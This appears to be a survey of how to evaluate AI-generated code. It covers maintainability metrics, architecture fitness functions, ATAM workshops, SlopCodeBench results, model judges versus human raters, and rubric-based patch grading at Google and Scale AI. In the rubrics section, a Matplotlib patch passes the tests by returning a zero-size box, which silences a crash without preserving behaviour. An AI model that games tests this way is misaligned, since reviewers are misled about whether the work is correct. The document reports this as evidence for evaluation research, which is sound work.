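Time and ratings in an experiment are only proxies for maintenance. MaintainCoder, a study that Kadam cites, measured it more directly by checking whether generated programs still worked after their requirements changed. The Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity gave conflicting results in that study. Pipelines of several cooperating model agents produced code that had a high index but lost correctness when the requirements changed, so the index would have been a bad guide for choosing code that survives modification.

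### Human inspection and static profiling

Szych and Schwerk ran SonarQube on nine versions of their bioinformatics program, three from each of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4. Every version got an A in all three categories, but only two ran without manual repairs, and none passed more than five of the seven tests.

Ten developers then reviewed one program from each model. They criticised GPT-4.1's program for unhelpful comments, missing documentation, a chaotic structure and hard-coded values that users should have been able to set. The assignment had asked for easy configuration, but SonarQube checks code against general rules and had no access to the assignment.

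Every program got an A, so the grades were useless for comparing them. The detailed figures were more informative. SonarQube estimated that fixing the violations would take 64 minutes for the GPT-4.1 program, 41 for Claude's and 27 for DeepSeek's. None of the ten developers chose the GPT-4.1 program as the one they would rather work on, which would happen less than 2% of the time if they had picked at random. Six chose Claude's program and four chose DeepSeek's, even though Claude's had 11 violations and DeepSeek's had six. With only ten people, that split is no evidence of a real preference.

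Huang and colleagues' study of LiveCodeBench programs is broader but includes no human ratings. They profiled 65,663 Python programs from 73 models with Pylint, SonarQube and Radon, a tool that computes complexity and the Maintainability Index. Models with similar pass rates wrote noticeably different code, even among programs that passed the tests. The more successful models tended to write longer and more complex programs. Yet programs that passed had a higher Maintainability Index and fewer maintainability violations on average than programs that failed. Some failed programs were probably incomplete, which would make them look short and simple. On HumanEval, an older benchmark of short functions, the link between correctness and longer code was weaker.

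One comparison in the results shows how much a score can depend on the tool. On easy tasks, correct programs from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly the same size and complexity:

| Average per correct program | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of source code | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Comment lines | 0.02 | 11.9 |
| Maintainability Index | 65 | 81 |
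| Pylint findings | 6.4 | 9.3 |

The 16-point difference in the index comes largely from comments, because Radon's version of the formula adds a term for them. Gemini wrote almost one comment line for each line of code, which raises the index whether the comments help or just repeat the code. Pylint ranks the two models in the opposite order. Radon also rescales the index to run from 0 to 100, so its scores can't be compared with the 69 and 106 in the worked example.

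Competitive-programming tasks rarely involve files, passwords or databases, so their solutions have few places where security flaws could occur. The near absence of security findings in this data is therefore little evidence of secure coding.

Metrics become harder to interpret when someone changes code to improve it. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) examined changes AI agents made to improve readability. The number of lines rose in 71.5% of them, cyclomatic complexity improved in only 9.7%, and the Maintainability Index tended to fall. The agents may have made the code worse, or they may have split dense expressions into clearer steps, which takes more lines. The metrics cannot distinguish between these explanations, but ratings of the code before and after each change could.

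Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, found a way to see how much of an improvement depends on where the code is cut. Each time an agent changed some code, a tool gave it a list of the changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6. The outcome was erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions scoring above 10:

$$E_{10} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,c_f>10} c_f\sqrt{n_f}}{\sum_f c_f\sqrt{n_f}}$$

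Here $c_f$ is the complexity of function $f$ and $n_f$ is its number of lines. On SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extend their own programs, GPT-6 Luna's erosion was 0.70 with general reminders and almost zero with the list.

Chapados and colleagues then moved every eligible single-use helper back into the function that called it and measured again. For the three models in this check, only 8% to 18% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained. On Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries from specifications, the range was 3% to 46%. The agents did simplify the code somewhat, since total branching on SlopCodeBench fell by 14% to 21%. The feedback had no detectable effect on how many hidden tests the programs passed.

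This check can be harsh, because a well-named helper may be worth having even if the program calls it only once. Chapados and colleagues do not claim that it isolates the effect of splitting. It is still useful in an evaluation. If an improvement disappears when the helpers are merged back into the code that calls them, a person should look at whether the new boundaries make sense.

### Validating a metric

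An evaluator should first choose the outcome the metric is supposed to track, since cognitive complexity, for example, looks good or bad depending on whether that outcome is time, ratings or correct answers. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends evidence from maintenance, such as how often changes fail, how long modifications take after a fault and how much effort reviewers spend. Those records accumulate slowly, so most evaluators will need ratings. At least two reviewers should rate each piece of code without seeing its metrics, and the sample should include code of many sizes and some with extreme scores.

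Disagreement among reviewers limits how closely any metric can correlate with their ratings. If two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.5, even a perfect metric would correlate with one reviewer's ratings at about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Averaging three reviewers' ratings raises that limit to about 0.87. A correlation of 0.4 with one inconsistent reviewer's ratings is therefore more impressive than the same correlation with the average of several reviewers' ratings.

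The next step is to group the code by length, for example under 20 lines, 20 to 50 and over 50, and correlate the metric with the ratings within each group. Rank correlation suits this better than Pearson correlation because a few huge functions can dominate the raw values. A metric that correlates with the ratings overall but not within any group was mostly measuring length. However, correlations in small groups are noisy. With 50 functions in a group, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.28 in either direction. A partial correlation that controls for length is less noisy because it uses the whole sample, and it also adjusts for the differences in length that remain within a group.

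The metric then has to work on a project that wasn't used to choose it. Functions from one project share authors and habits, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of functions from separate projects. Chapados and colleagues estimated reductions in erosion on SWE-EVO, a benchmark in which agents update existing projects. Seven of their eight estimates were statistically distinguishable from zero when they treated each update as independent, but four were when they accounted for the updates coming from only six projects. A metric can also work less well on code from a different kind of author. Kadam cites readability models that were trained on human-written code and whose scores had only a limited correlation with developers' ratings of AI-generated Java.

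Finally, the evaluator predicts the ratings on the new project twice, once from line count alone and once from line count plus the metric. If the second prediction is no better, the evaluator can drop the metric. The test is worth repeating for each remaining metric, because cyclomatic and cognitive complexity overlap, and cognitive complexity may add nothing to a prediction that already uses cyclomatic complexity.

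An evaluation of patches also needs to check the metric on pairs of code from before and after a change. A metric that ranks unrelated functions well may still worsen when someone improves one of them, as may have happened with the agents' readability changes. Reviewers can pick the version they prefer in each pair without knowing which came first, and the evaluator can count how often the metric matches their choices.

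### Where metrics remain useful

A metric can find extreme functions even if it cannot rank ordinary ones. *Clean Code In Practice* (2025) measured code from Apache, Google and Microsoft and found that most functions had a complexity of at most 5, no more than 40 lines and no more than six arguments. A new function with a complexity of 40 is far outside that range, and pointing it out to a reviewer takes almost no effort. When a project has enough code, its own distribution is a better baseline, since a parser and a web form have different normal ranges.

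An evaluator can scan code quickly with a simple complexity estimator, since exact measurement is rarely necessary for this. *Complexity concentration as a god-class and god-method detector* (2026) compared estimates from the program text with the values that the established checker PMD computes for Java methods. The rank correlations were 0.95 for cyclomatic complexity and 0.97 for cognitive complexity. These correlations show only that the estimates and PMD's values rank methods similarly.

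Measuring cognitive complexity as well as method length avoids some pointless warnings. *What extraction cannot slim, and whether function injection can* (2026) examined methods in 580 Java repositories, focusing on those that programmers cannot shorten by moving parts into helpers. About a third of these were tables and literals, such as long lists of fixed values, and they had little or no cognitive complexity per line. Loops with early exits had about 0.6 points per line. A length limit alone would flag both kinds, although the lists contain almost no logic to untangle.

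Metrics can also catch regressions, meaning code that gets worse over time, if the evaluator measures the code that changed. In the SWE-EVO projects, about 0.33 of the complexity was already in functions scoring above 10 before the agents began. Complexity feedback changed the final figure by only about 0.004 on average, because most of the code was there from the start. A project-wide score would hide a bad patch for the same reason. Comparing each function the patch changed with its earlier version shows the damage, and reporting the worst function alongside the average keeps many tiny helper functions from hiding it.

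## Evaluating architecture with automated checks and scenario reviews

The metrics in the previous section mostly describe single functions. A system made entirely of short, simple functions can still be hard to change if its parts depend on each other in awkward ways. A system's architecture consists of its parts, the connections between them and the rules they follow.

You can judge an architecture only when someone has to change the system. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code-search tool that initially handles only Python files. A programmer can write Python-specific logic throughout, and the first version will pass all its tests. Later tasks add JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java. A design with a separate parser for each language needs an addition each time, while the hard-coded design needs rewriting. Both designs would pass any test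 of the first version, and if nobody had asked for a second language, the hard-coded one would have been less work.

Improving one quality often worsens another. An online shop that copies each order to a second data centre before confirming it is less likely to lose orders, but its customers wait longer. *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents* (Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel, 2026) repeats the textbook view that an architecture can be suitable or unsuitable for a project but not good or bad in itself. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the system is for before scoring its design.

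### Fitness functions

A fitness function is an automated check that a system still has a chosen architectural property. Ford, Parsons and Kua popularised the idea in *Building Evolutionary Architectures* (2017). They took the name from optimisation, where a fitness function summarises how close a design comes to its aims (Ford, *Evolutionary Architectures*).

*Building Evolutionary Architectures* distinguishes atomic fitness functions, which test one aspect of the architecture in a single context, from holistic ones, which test a combination of aspects in a shared context. Fitness functions can also be triggered, meaning that they run after an event such as a new patch, or continual, meaning that they run all the time. Here are three checks for the online shop:

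| Check | How it works | Type | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order code must not depend on web-page code | Read the import statements and fail on any import from `orders` to `web` | Atomic, triggered by each patch | Dependencies through a shared database table |
| No dependency cycles | Build a graph of all imports and look for loops | Atomic, triggered by each patch | Loops that arise only while the system runs |
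| 95% of checkouts finish within 300 milliseconds | Send simulated checkouts, or time real ones | Holistic, triggered before a release or continual in production | Slow cases that the simulation leaves out |

The first rule lets the shop redesign its pages, or add a mobile app, without changing the code that handles orders. The second keeps modules separable, because programmers can't test or release one module in a cycle without the others.

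A simple check for import cycles repeatedly deletes modules that import nothing from the modules that remain. Suppose `web` imports `orders`, `orders` imports `billing`, and `billing` imports `customers`. The check deletes `customers` first, then `billing`, `orders` and `web`, so there is no cycle. If `customers` also imports `orders`, the check fails because every module imports another and none can be deleted.

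These checks need some maintenance. If someone renames `orders`, the first rule will match no files and always pass, so it should fail when the folder is missing. An old system may already contain hundreds of forbidden imports, but its owners can save a list of them and block only new ones. Load tests give slightly different results each time, so a limit just above the normal time will reject good patches.

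Many architectural rules exist only as prose in architecture decision records, short files that state a decision, its context and its consequences. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can check code against such records, using 980 records from 109 open-source projects. For each decision, a program retrieved the five most similar pieces of code, and a model classified them as compliant, non-compliant or insufficient to answer. Three more models reviewed its reasoning, and human experts checked a sample.

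The best models were more than 90% accurate in that sample, but accuracy was lower for decisions about deployment or company organisation, which the code often doesn't show. The experts saw the models' explanations before judging them, which may have made them more likely to agree. The instructions also told the model to report non-compliance if the retrieved code contained no trace of the decision. With only five pieces of code, a model could easily report a violation when the relevant code was somewhere else. Such warnings are worth a reviewer's attention, but they are weak grounds for blocking a patch automatically.

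### Coupling, instability and distance

A rule against a dependency requires someone to decide which dependency to forbid. In the 1990s, the software engineer Robert C. Martin proposed metrics that score every package, or group of related classes, without such a decision. $C_a$ is the number of incoming dependencies from outside the package, and $C_e$ is the number of outgoing ones. Instability is the outgoing share:

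$$I = \frac{C_e}{C_a + C_e}$$

A package with an instability of 0 has dependents but depends on no other package. Changing it is risky, but it rarely needs to change when other packages do. A package with an instability of 1 depends on others but has no dependents, so programmers can change it freely.

Abstractness, $A$, is the share of a package's classes that are abstract, meaning that they specify operations but leave at least some of the implementation to other classes. Martin's idea was that packages with many dependents should be mostly abstract, because programmers can then add new implementations without changing the code that others rely on. Distance measures how far a package is from that balance, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

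$$D = |A + I - 1|$$

A library of date and text functions might have eight incoming dependencies, two outgoing ones and an abstractness of 0.1. Its instability would be 2 / (8 + 2) = 0.2, and its distance would be |0.1 + 0.2 − 1| = 0.7.

The score is poor because a lot of other code relies on the library's concrete classes. But this causes harm only when those classes change, and a function that formats dates may stay the same for years. Adding abstract classes would improve the score but give readers more files to look through. Adding six needless outgoing dependencies would also improve it, by raising the library's instability to 0.5 and lowering its distance to 0.4, even though the library would be worse.

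A reviewer can check the version history to see whether the library really is stable and then record an exception. Decision records already have suitable fields, since the ones Su and colleagues used contain a status, context, decision and consequences. An invented example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Accepted by two maintainers; review again in 12 months |
| Context | Distance is 0.7 and the project's limit is 0.5. The library changed three times in two years, and no change broke a caller. |
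| Decision | Keep the concrete classes. Raise the limit for this library to 0.75. |
| Consequences | A breaking change could affect all eight dependents. Reopen the decision if one occurs. |

Raising the limit is better than switching the check off. If the library gained four more incoming dependencies and nothing else changed, its distance would be about 0.76, which would trigger another review. The written reason also lets a later reviewer judge whether the exception still makes sense.

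### The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method

The system's owners have to decide which properties matter before anyone can write a fitness function. The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) is a structured workshop that helps them decide. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (1998). Kazman, Barbacci and colleagues write in *Experience with Performing Architecture Tradeoff Analysis* that its purpose is to learn where design decisions affect a quality, so that the team can put more analysis, design and prototyping into those decisions. The workshop doesn't produce an overall score.

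Carnegie Mellon University (2002) lists nine steps in two phases. In the first three steps, the evaluation team explains the method, someone presents the business goals, and the architect presents the architecture. The online shop's goals might be to handle seasonal sales and never lose a confirmed order.

In step four, the team identifies the main architectural approaches without analysing them yet. One of the shop's approaches is to copy each order to a second data centre before confirming it.

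Step five produces a utility tree. Its root is the overall usefulness of the system, its branches are qualities that divide into narrower concerns, and its leaves are scenarios specific enough to check. Participants rank each scenario by its importance to the business and by how difficult it will be to achieve:

| Quality | Concern | Scenario | Importance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Checkout time | At 500 checkouts a second, 95% finish within 300 milliseconds | High | High |
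| Reliability | Lost orders | If the main data centre fails, every confirmed order survives | High | Medium |
| Maintainability | Payment providers | Two programmers can add a new provider within a week | Medium | Medium |

In step six, the team takes the highest-ranked scenarios and asks how the architecture would respond to them. Suppose the architect estimates that a checkout at peak load spends 180 milliseconds on payment, 40 on saving the order and 60 on copying it. The total is 280 milliseconds, which leaves only 20 to spare. The team records its findings under four headings:

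- A sensitivity point is a design decision that strongly affects whether the system achieves a scenario. Copying before confirmation is a sensitivity point for checkout time.
- A trade-off point is a decision that affects two or more qualities, usually in opposite directions. Copying before confirmation is also a trade-off point, because it protects orders but slows down checkout.
- A risk is a decision that could cause harm if nobody deals with it. The shop plans to add a fraud check to every checkout, and 20 milliseconds may not be enough for it.
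- A non-risk is a decision that the team considers safe under stated assumptions, such as keeping product photographs on a separate server.

The second phase brings in a wider group of stakeholders, the people who use, run, pay for or maintain the system. In step seven, they suggest and rank scenarios of their own. Carnegie Mellon's rules require the evaluators to write down stakeholders' exact words. A support worker might ask what happens when a customer presses the payment button twice, which the architect may not have considered. The evaluators analyse the highest-ranked new scenarios in step eight and present their results in step nine.

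### From a scenario to an automated check

The checkout scenario specifies a load, a measurement and a limit, so a programmer can turn it into a fitness function. Before each release, a script sends 500 simulated checkouts a second to a copy of the system for ten minutes, and blocks the release if more than 5% take longer than 300 milliseconds. The script has to time whole checkouts, because adding the 95th percentiles of the separate stages does not generally give the 95th percentile of the total.

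Used alone, this check could do harm, because a programmer could easily pass it by confirming each order before copying it, which saves 60 milliseconds but can lose orders if the data centre fails. The team knows from the workshop's trade-off point that it needs a second check. During the load test, another script can shut down the main database and look for every confirmed order in the second data centre.

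The scripts can't determine whether 300 milliseconds is the right limit, whether 500 checkouts a second is a realistic peak, or which requirement to relax if the fraud check makes it impossible to meet both. These choices depend on what the shop's owners want and can afford. A weighted total wouldn't avoid them, because someone would still have to choose the weights.

The payment-provider scenario is also harder to automate because the change hasn't happened yet. ATAM's predecessor, the Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM), was designed for such cases. *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan, 2026) explains that SAAM classes a scenario as direct if the architecture already supports it and indirect if the architecture would have to change. For each indirect scenario, reviewers list the affected components and estimate the work. Once someone adds a provider,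 they can compare their estimate with the actual time, which gives the shop a record of how accurate its reviews are.

### Structural decay in SlopCodeBench

SlopCodeBench tests designs by having agents modify the code they wrote. It contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 tasks, called checkpoints. An agent writes a program for the first checkpoint of a problem, then extends its own code for each later one without access to the earlier conversation. The instructions specify only the program's external behavior, and the agent can't see the tests, so it has to choose its own internal structure.

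Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. None solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Orlanski's team also measured erosion, the share of complexity in functions with a complexity score above 10, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one program by Opus 4.7, the main function grew over eight checkpoints from 38 lines with a complexity of 13 to 240 lines with a complexity of 92. It handled seven options with near-identical blocks of code and no shared helper.

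The agents' programs had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for the latest versions of 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the human projects. That ratio doesn't compare equal amounts of work, because an agent's step was a whole new feature, while a human step ran from one sampled commit to the next. The agents' instructions didn't mention quality. When a different prompt asked GPT-5.5 to avoid oversized functions and other bad habits, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but its share of fully correct checkpoints also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

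Orlanski and colleagues do not report checking the erosion score against human judgement. Their "calibration against human code" compares agents' programs with programs that people wrote, but nobody rated how well designed any of them were. The score may therefore reflect a real problem or just a difference in style. Chapados and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution, because most of the improvement in erosion vanished once single-use helpers were moved back into their callers.

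The paper does test whether erosion predicts trouble at the next checkpoint:

| Measure | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion had almost no relationship with whether the agent's next extension worked, and a plain line count predicted both outcomes better. Using other complexity thresholds and size adjustments made little difference. The evidence for using erosion as a measure of maintainability is therefore weak. The result doesn't rule out harm, because no problem has more than eight checkpoints and people may struggle with huge functions more than agents do.

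Erosion is also a poor measure of architecture, since it can't detect a forbidden dependency or Python-specific logic spread across 20 small functions. The benchmark's design is more useful for evaluating architecture than its score is. An evaluator could take two programs that pass the same tests, ask architects which they would rather extend, and have the same agent add the same new feature to both. If the program the architects prefer also takes less work to extend and breaks less often, that is direct evidence about the design.

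The results may also be out of date. Kadam tested 13 current models on benchmarks that included SlopCodeBench and found that maintainability improved as models became more capable.

### Comparing language models with human evaluators

Architecture workshops take so much staff time that there is an obvious reason to try language models. Kakran and colleagues cite an estimate of three to four person-weeks for one ATAM evaluation. Models do well on textbook material. Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam (2026), in *SAKE*, gave 11 models 2,154 multiple-choice questions about architecture and found high overall accuracy, although questions that link design choices to their effects were among the hardest. They treat the test as a first filter because it doesn't measure judgement about a real system with competing goals.

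In *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs*, Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2025) compared Microsoft Copilot with student teams who had carried out ATAM evaluations in a university course. They analysed seven of the nine teams, excluding two whose scenarios were poor. Copilot listed more trade-offs than the students in every case, and its choice of scenarios differed sharply from theirs in only four of 30 comparisons. The researchers concluded that Copilot's results were mostly better and more accurate.

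The data show only that Copilot's lists were longer. Nobody graded how serious the extra risks were, and some of the extra trade-offs involved cost or usability, which the students had been told to ignore. For example, one team named one trade-off and Copilot named six, but two of the additional five involved cost or usability. Students are also much easier to outperform than experienced architects.

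Kakran and colleagues used 18 ATAM and 21 SAAM evaluations that other people had published. They gave agents a structured summary of each system and had them play a customer, a manager, an architect and an evaluation team. Two of the three authors rated the agents' reports on a five-point scale. The abstract gives 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness, but these are the best averages on each measure and come from different models and methods. Across all combinations of model and method, average relevance ranged from 3.9 to 4.5 and average completeness from 3.2 to 3.9.

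The agents' main weakness was setting priorities. They listed minor problems, such as mismatched dependencies, ahead of structural ones, and the raters marked them down for it. They did sometimes raise concerns that were missing from the original evaluation. For a missile-defence simulation called Wargame 2000, Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised one about the time and cost of realistic simulations. A run took two to seven minutes and cost at most about $0.40. However, the agents worked from clean summaries, and their training data may have included some of the published evaluations.

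Kakran and colleagues also had a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rate the same reports. For the relevance of the SAAM reports, it ranked the three models in exactly the opposite order from the human raters:

| Model | Model judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.47 | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.89 | 4.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.74 | 4.38 |

Claude produced by far the most text on the SAAM cases, so the judge may have given longer reports higher scores, but Kakran and colleagues did not test this. An evaluator who relied on the judge would have picked the model whose reports people found least relevant.

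Only one of these studies compared its tool with professional architects, and it is very small. Elberzhager and colleagues had two architects and a tool built on language models rate the architecture documents of two projects. Each rated 25 statements, such as whether the documents justify the key design decisions, from 0 to 4. The tool's ratings differed from the architects' average by 27% for the well-documented project and 43% for the other. If these are percentages of the full scale, the results are not impressive. Two people rating at random would differ by 40% on average, and someone who always answered 2 would be off by 30% if the architects' ratings were spread evenly. The tool wasn't clearly faster either. It took 68 minutes on the first project, compared with the architects' 60, and 14 on the second, compared with their 22.

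That study used Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, which are now very old, so its figures don't show what current models can do. The team's practical experience may stay relevant for longer. Its first prototype used a language model for almost every criterion, and the results were hard to reproduce. For the public service, which covers more than 100 products, the team switched to ordinary code and established tools for most criteria and kept the language model for a few that are hard to check any other way.

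Evaluators can also compare a design with a reference instead of rating it directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation*, had models draw architecture diagrams from the written requirements of 68 projects. The diagrams usually included most of the reference's components but few of its connections. No system scored above 0.18 for connections on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Li and colleagues examined 233 of the missing connections and found that 65 could not be worked out from the requirements, so the low scores are partly due to the method.

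Similarity to the reference also didn't guarantee quality. A model judge rated the system with the best score for connections below plain GPT-5 on completeness, faithfulness to the requirements, soundness of the design and traceability. On 272 diagrams that three people also rated, only about 73% of the judge's scores were within one point of theirs on a five-point scale.

*From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (Albuquerque, Renan, et al., 2026) found that automated scores and expert judgment agreed. OpenAI's o3 designed two small systems, with and without worked examples in its prompt. The examples raised the score for how closely connections matched a reference from 0.61 to 0.82, and experts who didn't know which designs used examples also preferred those that did. Each condition was run only once, so this is weak evidence that similarity to a reference can be informative.

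None of these comparisons checked whether the risks that people or models identified went on to cause problems. An evaluator could test this with old designs by giving architects and models only the original documents, then counting how many later costly changes each predicted and how many of their warnings never led to problems. The projects would have to be private or obscure, because a model trained on accounts of a well-known system's failures could recall them instead of predicting them.

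## Writing criteria that reviewers apply the same way

Metrics and fitness functions leave many questions to reviewers. Two careful reviewers may judge the same patch differently because they have different ideas of what it must achieve. Agreeing on written requirements first removes much of this disagreement. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this effect at Google in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*.

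### One set of patches, several rubrics

The patches came from an AI agent that repairs bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs. Every patch made the failing test pass, so the test couldn't separate good fixes from bad ones.

In a preliminary experiment, three of the researchers judged 52 patches for five bugs. For each bug, they each read the report and the accepted fix, wrote a rubric, and marked every patch valid or invalid. They each also judged the same patches with a colleague's rubric.

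| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three raters, each using their own rubric | 0.31 |
| One rater, using two different rubrics | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two raters, sharing a rubric | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new raters, sharing refined rubrics | 0.66 |

The first and last figures are Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to three or more raters. People who switched rubrics agreed with themselves less than two people who shared a rubric agreed with each other, so much of the apparent difference between raters came from the rubrics. The raters had disagreed about the root cause of a bug, non-functional requirements and whether to accept unnecessary changes, and they had sometimes misread the code.

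The three raters used these disagreements to design a template with a section for the root cause, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. They then wrote refined rubrics for the five bugs and gave them to three people who had not taken part in the study, which produced the 0.66. That figure is probably a little high, because the refined rubrics drew on arguments about the same 52 patches. The new raters also never judged the patches without a rubric, so there is no baseline for them.

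### A model drafts, people edit, a model judges

Writing a rubric for every bug takes time, so Shi and colleagues split the work into two stages. In the first stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from the bug description and the accepted fix. One developer edits the draft and records the reasons, and a second developer checks the edits. In the second stage, the same model uses the finished rubric to judge any number of patches for that bug.

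The developers revised 44 of the 50 drafts. The median revision amounted to 14% of the draft's length. They mostly deleted material, cutting from 39 drafts and adding to only three. In 31 drafts they removed demands that a correct fix need not meet, such as "changes must be minimal" or a requirement for extra comments. Ten drafts had requirements that fitted the original fix too closely, and nine contained factual errors.

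To test the judge, three raters independently labelled 115 patches for 48 bugs, using the finished rubrics. They were unanimous on 81 patches and discussed the other 34 until they reached a consensus. The last row of this table follows from the published counts:

| Patches | Number | Judge's errors | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 115 | 25 | 0.57 | 65% | 93% |
| Raters unanimous | 81 | 10 | 0.75 | 80% | 94% |
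| Raters initially split | 34 | 15 | 0.22 | 36% | 89% |

The 0.75 overstates how well the method works because it leaves out the hard cases. An evaluator can't leave them out in practice, since identifying the clear patches would take the three human reviews that the judge is supposed to replace. The judge accepted 22 of the disputed patches, but the raters eventually accepted only nine. The consensus may be wrong in some of these cases, given that the raters started out divided. Still, 0.57 is the better guide to how the judge would do on a new batch. For comparison, the individual raters' average kappa with the consensus was 0.76, although they had helped to form that consensus.

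The judge is more useful for discarding patches than for approving them. It rejected 52, and the raters considered only three of those valid.

With the unedited drafts, the judge's overall kappa was only 0.38 and its recall 66%, which Shi and colleagues take as proof that the human edits are indispensable. The comparison is a bit unfair to the drafts, because the raters had used the edited rubrics to produce the reference labels, giving a judge with the same rubrics an advantage.

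### Agreement is not validity

All these kappas measure whether people, or people and a model, applied a rubric the same way. If the rubric is wrong, raters can agree perfectly and still give wrong ratings.

This happened on a small scale at Google. The judge rejected five patches partly for supposed compilation errors, although all five had already compiled and passed the test. The rubric required changes to a header file and its dependencies, but the rejected code didn't use the header, so it didn't need those changes. A person who followed the rubric exactly would have made the same mistake.

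The paper's example rubric is a less obvious case. It covers a bug where code reads a variable before anything has set it, and one requirement is that the patch set the initial value inside the class definition. A patch that set the same value in every constructor would also fix the bug but would fail this requirement. The requirement may be a sensible project convention or just a description of the original fix, and we can't tell which from agreement between raters.

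These requirements greatly affect the results. When the judge assessed all 504 patches that had passed the bug's test, it rejected 219, about 61% of them for breaking specific rules in the rubric, including rules on style and design. If many of those rules are unnecessary, the agent is considerably better than these results suggest.

Training the raters doesn't solve this problem. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a benchmark about changes in policy, reports that training made two annotators converge on a strict definition. Their labels then agreed poorly with earlier ones made under a looser definition, and the training could not show which definition was right.

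To check a rubric's validity, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the rubric. One option is to collect several correct fixes that work in different ways, add some known to be bad, and see which ones pass. If a good fix fails, someone should look at the criterion it failed.

### Rubrics written by an agent

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, that leaves out the human editors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores a repository as it stood before the fix and, unlike Google's drafting model, doesn't see the accepted fix. It writes an average of more than 20 criteria per issue, covering the scope of the edits, the match with the issue, integrity (for example, not weakening tests) and the intended behaviour at run time. GPT-5 then answers yes or no to each criterion without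 running the code, and the patch's score is the weighted share of yes answers.

Two smaller models each produced 16 patches for every issue in SWE-bench Verified. Each selection method then picked one patch per issue, and the table shows how often its choice passed the hidden tests:

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
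| Best result on tests an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Most similar to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Model judge with no rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Agentic Rubrics achieved 63% and 56% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 50% and 41% for the judge without a rubric. Its scores also separated passing from failing patches fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.886, so a randomly chosen passing patch would outscore a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time.

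Rubrics worked better when the model writing them could read the repository. When the same model wrote them from the issue text alone, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points, which left the method no better than the plain judge on Qwen3-32B's patches. Without access to the repository, the model wrote criteria that described code indirectly, such as the file "that contains HTML generation logic", instead of naming the class and the file.

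The main weakness of this evidence is that hidden tests decided which choices were right. The experiment shows that rubrics can predict test results, but rubrics are meant to catch what tests miss. Raghavendra and colleagues also examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful and 46% as over-specified, redundant or otherwise unhelpful, but they report no human check of those labels.

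One patch to the plotting library Matplotlib stopped a crash by returning a box of zero size, so the program ignored an inset chart when it laid out the figure. The patch passed the tests but failed a criterion about preserving the inset's position and size. A criterion for a Django issue, however, limited the changes to lines 1218–1230 of one file, which a good fix could violate. The accepted human fixes scored only 0.82 on average. They lost points mostly on the scope of the edits, which suggests the criteria were too strict, although METR's maintainers also refused about a third of human patches.

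Unedited rubrics may do less harm here, where the task is to choose the best of 16 patches, than at Google, where each patch is judged valid or invalid. An unnecessary criterion that all 16 patches fail lowers every score equally and doesn't change which one is chosen, but with a pass mark it can cause every good fix to be rejected. Human editing therefore matters most when the rubric has a pass mark.

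### Turning "clean code" into checkable criteria

"The code is clean" is a poor criterion because reviewers have to invent the standard themselves. For METR's stdlib-js task, where the agent wrote a function that cuts a string by visible characters, an evaluator could replace it with these:

| Criterion | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Uses the library's existing function to count visible characters, or explains why it is unsuitable | Look for a second counting routine |
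| Adds no branch that can never run | Name an input that reaches each new branch |
| Leaves no unused imports, unused functions or commented-out code | Run static analysis, then read the patch |
| Changes only files that implement, test or document the new function | Read the list of changed files |
| Documents every parameter and includes an example with a multi-part emoji | Read the documentation |

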